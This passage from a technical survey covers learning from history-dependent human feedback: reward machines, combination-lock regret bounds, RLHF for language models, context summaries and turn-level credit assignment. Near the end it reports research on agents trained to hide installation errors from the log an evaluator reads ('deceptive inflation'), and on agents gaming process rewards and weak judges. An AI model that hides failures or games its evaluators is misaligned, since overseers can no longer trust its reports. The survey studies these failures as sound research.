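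Of these methods, this one needs feedback closest to what people could supply. It needs only one label per episode, indicating whether the agent succeeded, failed or did not finish, and the learned reward doesn't have to fit every example. But Parać and colleagues assume the labels are always correct, so the method's tolerance for human mistakes is untested.

### Learning from demonstrations

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how to learn a reward machine from an expert's behaviour, without rewards or comparisons. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. In the key-and-treasure world, for example, an expert outside both zones heads for the key zone at first, but for the treasure zone after visiting the key zone. The method collects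 all such pairs of histories and uses a constraint solver to search for the smallest machine that assigns the two histories in each pair to different states.

Shehab's team prove that this recovers a machine that leads to the same behaviour as the true one, if the expert's policy is known for long enough histories and the number of states has a known upper limit. Transitions that never occur in the expert's environment remain unknown, so the machine may fail in other environments.

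The proof requires the exact probability of each action after each history. It also assumes that the expert is optimal in a particular sense, choosing better actions more often but with some randomness. Demonstrations by real people provide only estimates of these probabilities. The estimates for two histories that lead to the same state would almost always differ slightly, and the solver would treat them as different states. A practical version would need a statistical test to decide which differences are real, and it would need to allow for human mistakes.

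### Using the machine

Once the agent has a machine, it augments the environment state with the machine state. In the key-and-treasure world, three zones and two machine states make six combined states. If the agent knows how the environment behaves, it can compute the best policy directly. Otherwise, it can learn the policy with an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning.

The explicit list of states also lets the agent learn more from each step. After every move, it can work out the reward and next machine state for each state the machine could have been in, and update all the corresponding value estimates. If it enters the treasure zone without the key, it earns nothing, but it also learns what the same move would be worth with the key. Corazza and colleagues show that this technique still works with noisy rewards. The technique requires that the hidden state not affect the environment.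 If carrying the key slowed the robot down, moves made without it would give misleading estimates.

For the same reason, an agent need not start learning from scratch when it gets a better machine. In Gaon and Brafman's version of R-max, the agent's estimates of how the environment responds to its actions remain valid when the machine changes, so the agent can compute a new policy without new data. The agents in Parać and colleagues' study instead discarded what they had learned whenever they got a new machine, and their performance dropped each time.

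Finally, the machine can guide an agent whose only reward comes at the end of a long task. Parać and colleagues give each machine state u a value Φ(u), the number of states in the machine minus the number of transitions still needed to finish. Moving from u to u′ earns a bonus of γΦ(u′) − Φ(u). Suppose a machine has six states and the agent must visit four places in order. With γ = 0.99, reaching the first place earns 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97, while each step before that earns 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02. Bonuses of this form keep every optimal policy optimal. In OfficeWorld they shortened training considerably, especially when the sensors were noisy. They also helped expose wrong machines, because an agent following a wrong machine's bonuses soon produces trajectories that contradict it.

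## The combination lock: how much feedback a history-dependent reward needs

Suppose a lock has six digits with ten options each. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, an agent may have to try all 10⁶ combinations. Now suppose the lock also clicks after each correct digit, as long as all the digits before it were correct. The agent can try options for the first digit until it hears a click, keep that digit and move on to the next. It finds the combination after at most 60 single-digit trials. With H digits and A options per digit, the worst case falls from Aᴴ combinations to A × H single-digit trials.

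Kausik and colleagues use this lock to study how much feedback a history-dependent reward needs. The click depends on history because a 7 in the third position earns it only if the first two digits were right. To predict the click, the agent needs to remember only the current position and one bit that records whether every digit so far was correct. The key-and-treasure task also needed only one bit. But the agent doesn't know which digits are correct, and finding out can take a million attempts.

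In the team's version, the click is sometimes too faint to hear, so the agent hears a correct digit's click only with probability q. If q is one half, the agent can try each option ten times. This raises the maximum to 600 trials and gives the agent a 99.4% chance of hearing at least one click for every correct digit.

### An evaluator with an internal state

The lock is a special case of a general framework. An episode has H steps, and the agent sees the states and its own actions but not the evaluator's internal state u, which corresponds to the hidden state in earlier sections. An unknown, possibly random rule determines u from the history. The evaluator gives feedback at p of the H steps, and this feedback depends on a reward r(sₜ, uₜ, aₜ). As before, the internal state does not affect the environment.

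Feedback comes in two kinds. The evaluator can score a single trajectory, for example by saying whether they are satisfied, which the paper calls cardinal feedback. In comparisons, or dueling feedback, the agent runs two trajectories and the evaluator's answer depends on the difference between their rewards. The setup covers ordinary RLHF and also reward machines, whose states can serve as u.

Learning in such a general setting may be hopeless, so Kausik's team add assumptions. The internal state must be a fixed function of the visible history, which rules out a mood that shifts at random. The true reward rule and the environment's transition probabilities must each belong to a known set of candidates. Answers may be noisy, for example because of careless mistakes, but a change in the reward must produce a roughly proportionate change in the average answer.

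### Memory without storing everything

The usual measure of learning speed is regret, the total reward an agent loses while it learns:

Regret = Σₖ [V* − V(πₖ)]

Here πₖ is the policy the agent uses in episode k, V is a policy's expected total reward, V* is the highest value any policy can reach, and the sum runs over T episodes. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average regret per episode stays constant. If it grows as √T, the average shrinks as 1/√T, so a hundred times as many episodes cut it to a tenth.

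An agent without memory may be unable to avoid regret proportional to T. In an example from the paper, the agent starts in state 1, and a coin toss picks state 1 or 2 at each later step. The evaluator approves if the agent takes one action until state 2 first appears and the other action from then on. An agent with one bit of memory always earns approval. If an agent without memory is in state 1 at the third step, it cannot tell whether state 2 appeared at the second step, so whatever it does is wrong half the time. It faces this choice in half of all episodes, so it fails in at least a quarter of them, even if it knows the step number.

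Storing the whole history would supply the memory, but an ordinary algorithm would then learn separately what follows each history. In the earlier example with ten states and four actions, there are 10³² histories. Nearly all of that work is redundant because only the reward depends on the history. To predict the next state, the algorithm needs to learn about only 40 state-action pairs, and every visit to a pair adds evidence about it, whatever came before.

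Kausik and colleagues' algorithm POR-UCRL therefore learns the two things separately. It keeps one set of hypotheses about the environment, containing all transition probabilities close to the frequencies observed so far. It keeps another about the evaluator, containing all reward rules that fit the feedback nearly as well as the best one. Each episode then goes as follows:

1. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under any surviving pair of hypotheses.
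2. The agent follows this policy for one episode.
3. The algorithm removes hypotheses that the new data contradict.

The optimism in step 1 makes the agent explore. If the policy does as well as predicted, the agent has lost nothing, and if it does worse, the data are evidence against the hypotheses behind the prediction.

With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of POR-UCRL is at most

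[p S √(HA) + Σₜ √(Eₜ Cₜ)] × √T

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, p the number of steps with feedback and T the number of episodes. The sum runs over the steps with feedback. Cₜ measures the size of the candidate set for step t as the logarithm of the number of rules needed to approximate every candidate closely. Eₜ, the eluder dimension, is roughly the length of the longest list of histories in which no reward can be reliably predicted from the ones before it.

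The term p S √(HA) comes from learning the environment. With ten states, four actions, twenty steps and feedback once per episode, it is about 89. If every history counted as a state, this term would grow exponentially with H. The sum over Eₜ and Cₜ comes from learning the evaluator's rule, and it stays small only if the candidate rules are limited in some way.

### What a click is worth

Learning the lock's rule takes a great deal of feedback because each candidate rule corresponds to one combination, and a wrong guess eliminates only that combination. The eluder dimension at the last digit is therefore at least a million. The main obstacle is the limited feedback rather than the number of candidates. Twenty questions that each halved the possibilities would be enough to find the right combination, but an agent that learns only whether the lock opened has to test one combination at a time,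 and nearly all of them fail.

No algorithm can avoid this problem if feedback comes only at the end. Kausik and colleagues prove that regret is then at least of order √(Aᴴ T), because each combination behaves like a separate slot machine, and playing one gives no information about the payout of another. The average loss per episode can stay large until there have been roughly as many episodes as there are combinations.

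Clicks make the problem easy for a person, but the guarantee for POR-UCRL hardly improves. The algorithm learns a separate reward rule for each step. When a 7 in the first position clicks, the algorithm discards the rules for step 1 that are inconsistent with the click. All million combinations remain candidates for step 6, because nothing in the algorithm connects the two steps.

An existing algorithm called GOLF connects them. It learns Q, the expected future reward of an action given the whole history, without a separate model of the environment or the reward. With a reliable click, the correct value of Q at step t is H − t + 1 if the first t digits are all right, and 0 otherwise. One combination thus determines Q at all six steps, and a click for 7 in the first position eliminates the 900,000 combinations that start with another digit. GOLF uses this through the Bellman error, the gap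 between Q at one step and the reward plus the best Q at the next.

Under earlier analyses of GOLF, which treated the error at each step in isolation, the lock has a dimension of at least Aᴴ − 2, even with clicks. Kausik's team define a history-aware dimension D, which measures how hard it is to reduce the error at a step once the errors at earlier steps are small. For the lock with a click at every step, D is A, because only ten options remain for a digit once the agent knows the ones before it. GOLF's regret is at most of order p H √(D C T), where C measures the size of the set of candidate Q functions. If the feedback comes only at the end, D is again at least Aᴴ − 2.

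The team conclude that people who train neural networks on such tasks should use a single network to estimate Q at every step, because separate networks would lose the connection between steps.

### When feedback at the end is enough

An agent can sometimes learn quickly even when feedback comes late. If a lock displays how many digits were correct after each complete attempt, the agent can find the combination within 55 attempts by changing one digit at a time and watching the count. The count is a sum over the digits, whereas opening the lock requires all of them to be right at once.

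Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove results for both cases when the agent learns from recorded trajectories. If the step rewards add up, about H⁴/ε² trajectories, each with one noisy total, are enough to find a policy within ε of the best. That is H times as many trajectories as the agent would need with a reward for every step.

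If the outcome is a success only when all H steps succeed, any learner may need about 2ᴴ recorded trajectories. This holds even if the learner knows how the steps combine and the trajectories contain the right action at least half the time at every step. With 20 steps and 100,000 trajectories, the expected loss can still be 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, because all 20 right actions hardly ever appear in the same trajectory, even though each appears in many.

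Early and colleagues avoided this problem in Lunar Lander by using trajectories from agents training on the true reward. A single successful example can replace an exponential search, just as watching someone open the lock reveals the combination.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) finds similarly mixed results for agents that explore for themselves. If step rewards add up and one fixed mix of states and actions adequately covers what every candidate policy visits, giving feedback only at the end multiplies the number of episodes needed by just about H. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) had already found no inherent statistical gap between end and step feedback for recorded data with good coverage. But Chen's team also construct a two-step problem where the number of episodes needed with end feedback grows exponentially with the number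 of reward parameters d, while about d²/ε² episodes would be enough with a reward for each step.

Chen and colleagues also show that fitting the reward model separately from the agent, as ordinary RLHF does, can trap an exploring agent in a region where its data never correct the reward model, no matter how many episodes it runs. Their algorithm fits the reward and the value function together.

### Yes or no, once per episode

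An early theory of whole-trajectory feedback, by Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, assumed that the evaluator reports the sum of the step rewards. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, dropped that assumption. Their agent gets a single yes or no at the end of each episode, and the chance of a yes is

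P(yes) = 1 / [1 + exp(−w · φ(τ))]

where φ(τ) is a list of d known features of the trajectory τ, and w contains their unknown weights. They prove that regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes.

The features can depend on the whole history. In the key-and-treasure task, the only feature needed would be the number of treasure steps after the first visit to the key zone. But whoever supplies that feature must already know what to remember. A short list of features also does not guarantee fast learning. For the lock, 60 features are enough, one for each option in each position, if correct digits have small positive weights and wrong digits have large negative ones. But the regret bound contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the weights, so the search may still be very long. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) extends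 the approach from yes-or-no feedback to graded ratings and also requires known features. Kausik and colleagues replace the features with a set of candidate rules. When the features are known, their bound grows in proportion to d, while Chatterji's contains a power of d above three.

With a yes-or-no verdict, the best action can depend on the past even if the features add up over the steps. Suppose an agent's running total is 2 before the last step, where it can either keep its total or gamble, with equal chances of gaining or losing 2. Keeping the total gives an 88% chance of a yes, and gambling gives 74%. If the running total is −2, the chances are 12% and 26%, so gambling is better. To choose well, the agent needs to know its total so far, which the state may not record.

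The same formula makes verdicts on long episodes uninformative. At a total of 10 a yes is almost certain, and one more good step makes no visible difference. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) worked out the cost for small environments, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended the result to large ones. If the evaluator gives one yes-or-no verdict on each of m equal segments, regret contains the factor

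exp(H r / 2m)

where r is the largest possible reward for a step. For 20 steps and r = 1, the factor is about 22,000 with one verdict per episode, 12 with four and 1.6 with twenty. Regret also contains a factor of √m, but that is only 4.5 with twenty segments. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the exponential factor in the worst case.

When evaluators report numerical totals instead, the number of segments hardly matters. Cutting an episode into unequal segments based on what the agent did also brought no substantial improvement. All these results assume that step rewards are Markovian, so that an evaluator can judge each segment by itself. This assumption fails for the combination lock, because an evaluator who sees only the last three digits of an attempt cannot tell whether the lock should click.

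### Why comparisons are not scores

An agent that learns from comparisons while people are using it cannot simply apply an algorithm designed for scores by treating a pair of policies as one agent and the comparison as that agent's score. The score would be the reward of one trajectory minus the reward of the other, so the algorithm would maximise it by pairing the best policy with the worst. If their values are 1 and 0, users keep seeing one excellent and one useless result, and the average loss stays at one half. Kausik and colleagues prove that this approach fails whenever policies differ in value, for every score-based algorithm that would otherwise succeed.

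The remedy reuses the sets of surviving hypotheses. The algorithm first lists every policy that is best under at least one surviving hypothesis. It then picks the two policies on this list whose comparison is most uncertain, runs both and updates its hypotheses. The list excludes clearly bad policies, so as the hypotheses narrow, the performance of both chosen policies approaches the best available.

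The eluder dimension is at most nine times as large for comparisons as for scores, and the regret bound has the same form as before. Chen and colleagues, and Ren and Xie, also extend their results for additive rewards to Bradley–Terry comparisons, with extra constants that depend on the comparison model. Standard RLHF avoids the problem of bad pairs because the agent trains on the reward model's scores.

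### Following the slope

POR-UCRL and GOLF search whole sets of hypotheses, which is rarely practical. Most agents instead improve by small steps in the direction that raises expected reward. The method of Kar and colleagues does this while training a memory and a policy together. Their theorem bounds the gradient, which is the slope of expected reward with respect to the agent's parameters. Averaged over K episodes, the squared gradient shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K. The bound also grows with episode length H, as H³·⁵, so doubling the length requires 128 times as many episodes for the same guarantee.

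On the lock, a small gradient is little evidence that the agent performs well. If an agent picks every digit at random and the only reward is 1 for opening the lock, slightly increasing its preference for the correct first digit raises the expected reward at a rate of about 0.0000009. The gradient is almost zero before the agent has learned anything, so an agent that fails 999,999 times in a million nearly satisfies the theorem.

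If each click also earns a reward of 1, the rate is about 0.1, and the agent can detect the slope for the first digit. Once it reliably chooses that digit, the slope for the second becomes equally steep, and so on through the combination. Clicks therefore help an ordinary learning method for much the same reason they help GOLF.

### From bounds to practice

The upper bounds are far too loose for planning how much feedback to collect. For the six-digit lock with reliable clicks, GOLF's bound is roughly 423 × √T if we set the omitted constants to 1. The agent can't lose more than 6 points per episode anyway, so the bound adds no information until about 5,000 episodes, while a person who can hear the clicks needs 60 trials. A designer would also have to know the dimension of the candidate rules, which is easy to work out for a lock but very hard for a large neural network.

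Regret measures performance over episodes, not the computation done between them. Chatterji and colleagues note that the optimistic policy may be difficult to compute in their setting, and they offer an efficient algorithm only under further assumptions, including that a trajectory's features are the sum of its steps' features.

The lower bounds are pessimistic because they describe the hardest task in a class. A combination lock is hard because a nearly correct combination looks the same as a completely wrong one, but an evaluator watching a robot make coffee can usually see when it came close. Demonstrations and earlier training can also put the agent near a solution before it asks for any feedback.

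The bounds are more useful for deciding what feedback to ask people for. If the parts of a task contribute separately, a numerical score at the end is nearly as good as a score for every part, so evaluators don't need to score each one. If one early mistake ruins everything after it, feedback along the way may be exponentially more useful than a verdict at the end. Step-by-step feedback on a language model's reasoning is an attempt to provide this intermediate feedback. It works only if the evaluator can recognise a correct beginning before seeing how the attempt turns out, which is impossible in many tasks.

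## Language models: scoring a whole conversation or task

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, Kausik and colleagues describe each token as an action and all the text so far as the state. The reward model normally takes the same text as input, including the prompt and the complete response. A reward that depends on something said earlier is then already Markovian, because the current state includes the earlier words.

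### The text so far as the state

Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy and asks for a snack, and the assistant suggests an apple. The user asks for something more filling, and the assistant suggests toast with peanut butter. A reward model that takes only the last request and reply as input has to give this suggestion the same score whether or not the user mentioned an allergy earlier. The memoryless model of the coffee robot fails in the same way, and here the mention of the allergy plays the role of the hidden state. A reward model that takes the whole conversation as input can give the suggestion a low score if the user mentioned the allergy and a high score otherwise.

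This is the crude form of state augmentation, but it is practical here because a neural network can apply what it learned from one text to similar texts.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people normally compare two replies to the last prompt of a conversation, and training treats everything before the replies as part of the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model then compares the scores r(x, y) and r(x, y′), where x is the conversation so far and y and y′ are the two replies.

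Comparisons of this kind depend only on the difference between the two scores, so any amount f(x) could be added to both, and the comparisons can't show whether one history is better than another. This is harmless if the assistant only has to choose the next reply, but if training adds up scores from several turns, the assistant can raise its total by steering the conversation towards histories where f(x) happens to be high.

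### Text that leaves the context

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task exceeds this limit, the software around the model deletes the oldest text or replaces it with a summary. If this removes the mention of the allergy, the assistant is in the same position as Early's agents without the hidden state, because it can no longer tell which situation it is in. A judge who reads the full transcript can still score the peanut butter correctly, but one who reads only the shortened text can't.

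A running summary is a hidden state written in words. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) writes the summary as Sₜ = C(Sₜ₋₁, Δₜ), where Δₜ is the new text and C is the summariser. This has the same form as the update rule δ. Besides facts, the summary has to preserve what the agent has finished, what it still has to do and whether it should stop.

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's success depends on the summary of its earlier work. The agents fix bugs in real software projects. When about 10,000 tokens of context remain, a model summarises the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary and its two latest steps. With the same agent, replacing the weakest of three summarisers with the strongest raised the success rate from 49.0% to 55.5%.

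The team then trained a single model to do the work and write the summaries. They did not score the summaries separately, because a hand-designed measure might not reflect which details the agent will need. Instead, they trained every token, including those in the summaries, on the final result. One model's success rate rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. When the team left the summaries out of the training signal, it reached only 64.5%, and the summaries became shorter during training, whereas the trained summaries became longer and more detailed. A version trained without summaries, but with twice the context window, reached 64.0%.

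Summaries also make credit harder to assign, because they split one task into several pieces of text. The simplest method puts the final reward at the end of each piece, so an early summary appears to come just before success, although thousands of tokens separate them. Li's team reduced the credit for each piece according to the number of tokens written after it. Without this correction, the success rate fell to 63.0%. *MEMENTO* (2026) uses a simpler method for agents that write notes to themselves. It gives every token, including those in early notes, the same credit for the final outcome.

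### Changes the transcript does not show

Agents also act through tools, such as commands that change files or databases. The transcript contains the command and whatever text the tool returned, but not everything the command did. Two transcripts can be identical even if a backup file survived in only one case. In such cases the text is not the full state, so a reward model that reads only the text cannot score both results correctly.

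A grader can avoid part of this problem by inspecting the result. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) train agents to edit film trailers. They count the agent's workspace as part of the state and grade the finished edit rather than the agent's description of it. But a grader still misses anything it doesn't inspect. For example, the finished trailer would not show that the agent had deleted a backup.

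### A user who reacts

The user's mood and knowledge are also missing from the text. If a person scores a single finished reply, their changing mood fits the earlier formula for a hidden state, because it affects the score but not the text.

In a conversation, the user's mood also affects what happens next. A frustrated user writes a curt message or leaves, and a user who has understood an explanation asks a different question. The formula therefore doesn't apply, as with the household assistant whose owner might lock the kitchen. The language model also has to infer the mood from the messages.

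In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) treat the user as the rule that determines the next state. They trained small assistants in conversations with simulated users, with up to five messages from each side. Two language models judged each conversation as a whole. Their input included the user's goal, while the assistant's input included only the messages.

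The team kept the judges and the starting assistant fixed and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another had been fine-tuned on messages from real users, which are less cooperative and less predictable. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Assistant trained with | Tested with role-player | Tested with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
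| No simulator | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The team also asked 283 people to compare assistants during a writing task. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time. Both trained assistants had learned from whole-conversation scores given by the same judges, so the difference came from how the simulated users reacted.

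### One score or many

An outcome reward scores the result of a whole task or conversation, and can be based on a correct answer, a software test or a judge. A process reward scores the steps along the way, which requires either step labels from people or a judge model, or a method for inferring step scores from outcomes. A turn-level reward is a process reward that scores each complete response, including any tool call.

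A score for the whole text can represent any rule about that text, including a rule that one mistake makes the whole text fail. Scores for individual turns can do the same if each score depends on the whole history, because the last turn can receive the whole score. If each score depends only on its own turn, adding the scores gives a memoryless model again. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that helps write an article whose introduction and conclusion may each be good but not fit together.

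The reward for a whole task does not have to be a sum of turn scores. *AdaReasoner* (2026), a system that uses tools to answer questions about images, averages the scores for tool calls but multiplies the scores for correct formatting, so a single formatting error reduces the whole reward to zero. This would not be possible if the reward were a sum of independent turn scores.

An outcome reward can also miss problems in the intermediate steps, because it often depends only on the final answer. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) notes that two runs can earn the same outcome reward even when only one has evidence for its intermediate steps. The paper's process reward checks those steps separately.

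People giving feedback can also judge either whole conversations or single turns. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) favours comparing whole conversations, because only a complete conversation shows whether the user reached their goal. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) argues that a score for the whole conversation dilutes the effect of the few turns that may decide whether a user is satisfied.

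### Which turn deserves the credit

GRPO, a common training method for language models, makes several attempts at the same task and compares their outcomes. Each attempt i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (outcome of i − average outcome) / standard deviation of outcomes

If one of four attempts succeeds with a score of 1 and the others score 0, the successful attempt gets 1.5 and each failure gets −0.5. Training then makes every token of the successful attempt more likely and every token of the failures less likely, including the good early steps of an attempt that went wrong only at its last step.

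Turn-level methods add a second term:

Aᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢ + λ × (how far turn t scored above the average for that turn, in standard deviations)

With λ = 0.5, if the first turn of a failed attempt is one standard deviation above average, it gets −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. *VETTA* (2026) also estimates which tokens within a response mattered.

Zhao and colleagues tested this formula on trailer editing, with 716 training tasks from 43 films. A language model scored each turn, and the outcome score came from a comparison with the real trailer, from a different judge model, or from both. The agent's average outcome score on 81 tasks from other films was 0.284 before training and 0.413 after training on outcomes alone. Adding turn scores with a fixed weight made the agent worse on three of the four kinds of task. The turn scores kept rising while the agent reasoned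 at excessive length, repeated tool calls and finished fewer tasks.

The best agent, which used turn scores early in training and then only outcomes, averaged 0.447. Nearly all of the large gains came on tasks that involved adding sound and transitions. These were the longest tasks, at more than 60 turns, and the score on them rose from 0.201 with outcomes alone to 0.293. On the shorter tasks, outcomes alone did about as well. These results fit the theory of intermediate feedback from the combination lock, but they also show that a judge's score for a step can differ from the real progress it makes.

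Similar problems appear in training for step-by-step reasoning. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to the verdict on the answer. The model learned to write more and more steps. Another scheme divided the step rewards by the number of steps, which led to single-step solutions. *RLVP* (2026) warns that most learned step rewards are fragile once an agent starts to optimise them.

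### Scores that add up correctly

One kind of process reward adds up to the right total by construction. Let V be the chance of success from the current state under some reference policy, and Q the chance after a particular action. The advantage of the action is Q − V. If a search raises the chance of success from 50% to 70%, its advantage is 0.2, and if a wrong turn then lowers it to 20%, that step has an advantage of −0.5. On average, the advantages over a whole run add up to

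J(π) − J(μ)

where J(π) is the expected outcome of the agent's policy and J(μ) that of the reference policy. The second term is fixed, so the policy with the highest total is also the one with the best outcome. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that the advantages of any reference policy can serve as a process reward in this way.

It also proves that using Q itself as the reward can lead to a worse policy. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of success could repeat a pointless tool call and collect another 0.9 in reward each time, even though the advantage of such a call is 0.

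Wu and colleagues estimate a quantity like Q for conversations. For each possible reply, they simulate how the conversation might continue and average the scores of the results:

Reward for a reply = E[score of the whole conversation | history and reply]

Q and the advantage rank replies to the same message in the same order, because V is the same for all of them. In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary helpfulness judge gives a higher score to an assistant that immediately writes a program based on several unstated assumptions, but the forward-looking reward is higher for one that first asks what the user needs, because the user's answer leads to a correct program later.

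In a study with 201 people, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. It used role-playing language models as simulated users, and simulated users of this kind brought no benefit in Suh's study. The two teams used different base models and rewards, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

Other methods derive step scores from outcomes alone. *TRACE* (2026) estimates which tool calls brought a search agent closer to the answer, using neither step labels nor a separately trained process reward model. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a method for tutoring and recommendation that derives turn scores from outcomes and performs about as well as explicitly trained turn-level models, using far fewer resources.

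Whether outcomes contain enough information depends on the task. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a judge that writes out its thoughts before predicting whether a solution is correct. It proves that the thoughts must contain at least this much information about the individual steps:

uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to the judge's errors − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once every step label is known

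Suppose the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss (one bit) and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, which lowers the bound by 0.47 bits. If the step labels completely determine the outcome, the thoughts contain at least 0.53 bits of information about those labels. If 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain once every step label is known, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. A proof is close to the first case, while a conversation whose success depends on the user's mood may be closer to the second.

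### Judging long transcripts

Giving a reward model the whole history makes a correct reward possible, but the model still has to use that history. To test whether models do this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, collected 1,171 pairs of transcripts from tool-using agents. Each pair covers one task, and the model being tested has to pick the better transcript. Language models produced the reference answers, and two people who checked a sample of 291 pairs agreed well with each other.

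The best judge was right 70% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. A conventional reward model with 70 billion parameters reached 69%. Accuracy fell sharply for long inputs, and beyond 32,000 tokens several judges did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for judges that read both transcripts together, probably because they had to process twice as much text. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026), which tests how well judges assess language models' management of long-term memory, also found lower accuracy on longer transcripts. Some judges changed their verdict when the two candidates appeared in the opposite order.

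Some of the errors Wang's team found are failures to use history. If a user changed the request halfway through, weak judges often rewarded an agent for completing the original plan. They also tended to overlook a harmful final step after a series of helpful ones. In other errors, judges preferred unnecessary tool calls to a direct answer and gave credit for retrying a failed command without changing it, so an agent could easily raise its score by doing either.

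The judges in these tests date from early 2026 or before, and newer models may well be more accurate. But a judge that is more accurate on ordinary transcripts could still make errors that an agent could learn to exploit, as Tien's robots did.

### When the evaluator sees less than the agent

Early's evaluator knew about the key and Suh's judges knew the user's goal, which the agents they evaluated did not. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse case, in which the agent sees everything and the evaluator sees only part of it. For example, a user may see an assistant's answer but not the web pages the assistant read.

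The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges the trajectory by its expected return under that belief. Standard RLHF then learns

G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | o(τ)) G(τ′)

Here τ is what happened, o(τ) is what the evaluator saw, and B is the probability the evaluator gives to each trajectory τ′ that could explain o(τ). The sum runs over all such trajectories, and G is the true return. Even unlimited comparisons do not correct the error, because they only make the estimate of G_obs more precise.

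In one of Lang's examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the evaluator reads. If the log shows no output from the installation, either the agent skipped it or the installation failed and the agent hid the error. The table uses invented returns and assumes that the evaluator gives hiding a probability of 20%.

| What happened | Log | True return | Return in the evaluator's eyes |
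|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | success | 6 | 6 |
| Failed, error visible | error | −2 | −2 |
| Failed, error hidden | silent | −3 | −0.6 |
| Skipped | silent | 0 | −0.6 |

Suppose half of all installations succeed. An honest attempt has an expected return of 2, which the evaluator estimates correctly. An attempt that hides errors has a true expected return of 1.5, but the evaluator estimates it at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 2.7. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors. Lang's team call this deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better only by making the evaluator overestimate it more. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, since hiding errors earns a higher score.

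A more suspicious evaluator removes this incentive but can create another. Suppose only one installation in ten succeeds, so that skipping is best, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Skipping now appears to the evaluator to be worth −2.7, while an honest attempt is worth −1.2 and the evaluator values it correctly. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding a failure. Lang's team call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up real value so that the evaluator underestimates it less.

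They prove that if what the evaluator sees is a fixed function of what happened, and RLHF ranks a policy that is not truly optimal above one that is, the higher-ranked policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The errors would average out if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, but no real evaluator does.

A reward model with more memory cannot solve this problem, just as it cannot help when video clips are too short to judge. One possible remedy is to include the evaluator's belief B in the training formula. Lang's team tested this in four small simulated settings. Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them, while the corrected version found it in three.

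In the fourth, the feedback was compatible with several different returns. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has switched off error messages, so the evaluator's answers determine only an average value for the two cases. A learned reward could give a very high value to success with errors switched off and still fit every answer. The method also requires someone to know B, which differs from person to person. Lang and colleagues suggest either letting evaluators question the agent about what they did not see, or combining many judgements that are easy to collect with a few that are harder to collect but based on complete information.

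## When the evaluator's memory is biased

Even an evaluator who has seen everything can give a misleading score, because people remember experiences unevenly. Early and colleagues give the example of a holiday-planning agent trained on customers' star ratings. A customer gives one rating after coming home, and it may depend mostly on a few moments of the trip.

People tend to rate a past experience by its most intense moment, whether good or bad, and its final moment, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. They also tend to ignore how long the experience lasted, which is called duration neglect.

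### Cold water and colonoscopies

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports the best-known demonstration. In a short trial, 32 students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a long trial, they held the other hand in the same water for 60 seconds, then for 30 more while it warmed by about one degree but stayed unpleasant. They then chose which trial to repeat. 22 of the 32 chose the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one and more. In a replication, 24 of 37 did the same.

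During each trial the students used a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the extra half minute, 17 chose the long trial. Only five of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, chose it. The peak-end rule predicts this difference, because the long trial ended better only for people who felt relief. Just over half of the students remembered correctly which trial had lasted longer, but their judgements of duration were only weakly correlated with their choices (0.16).

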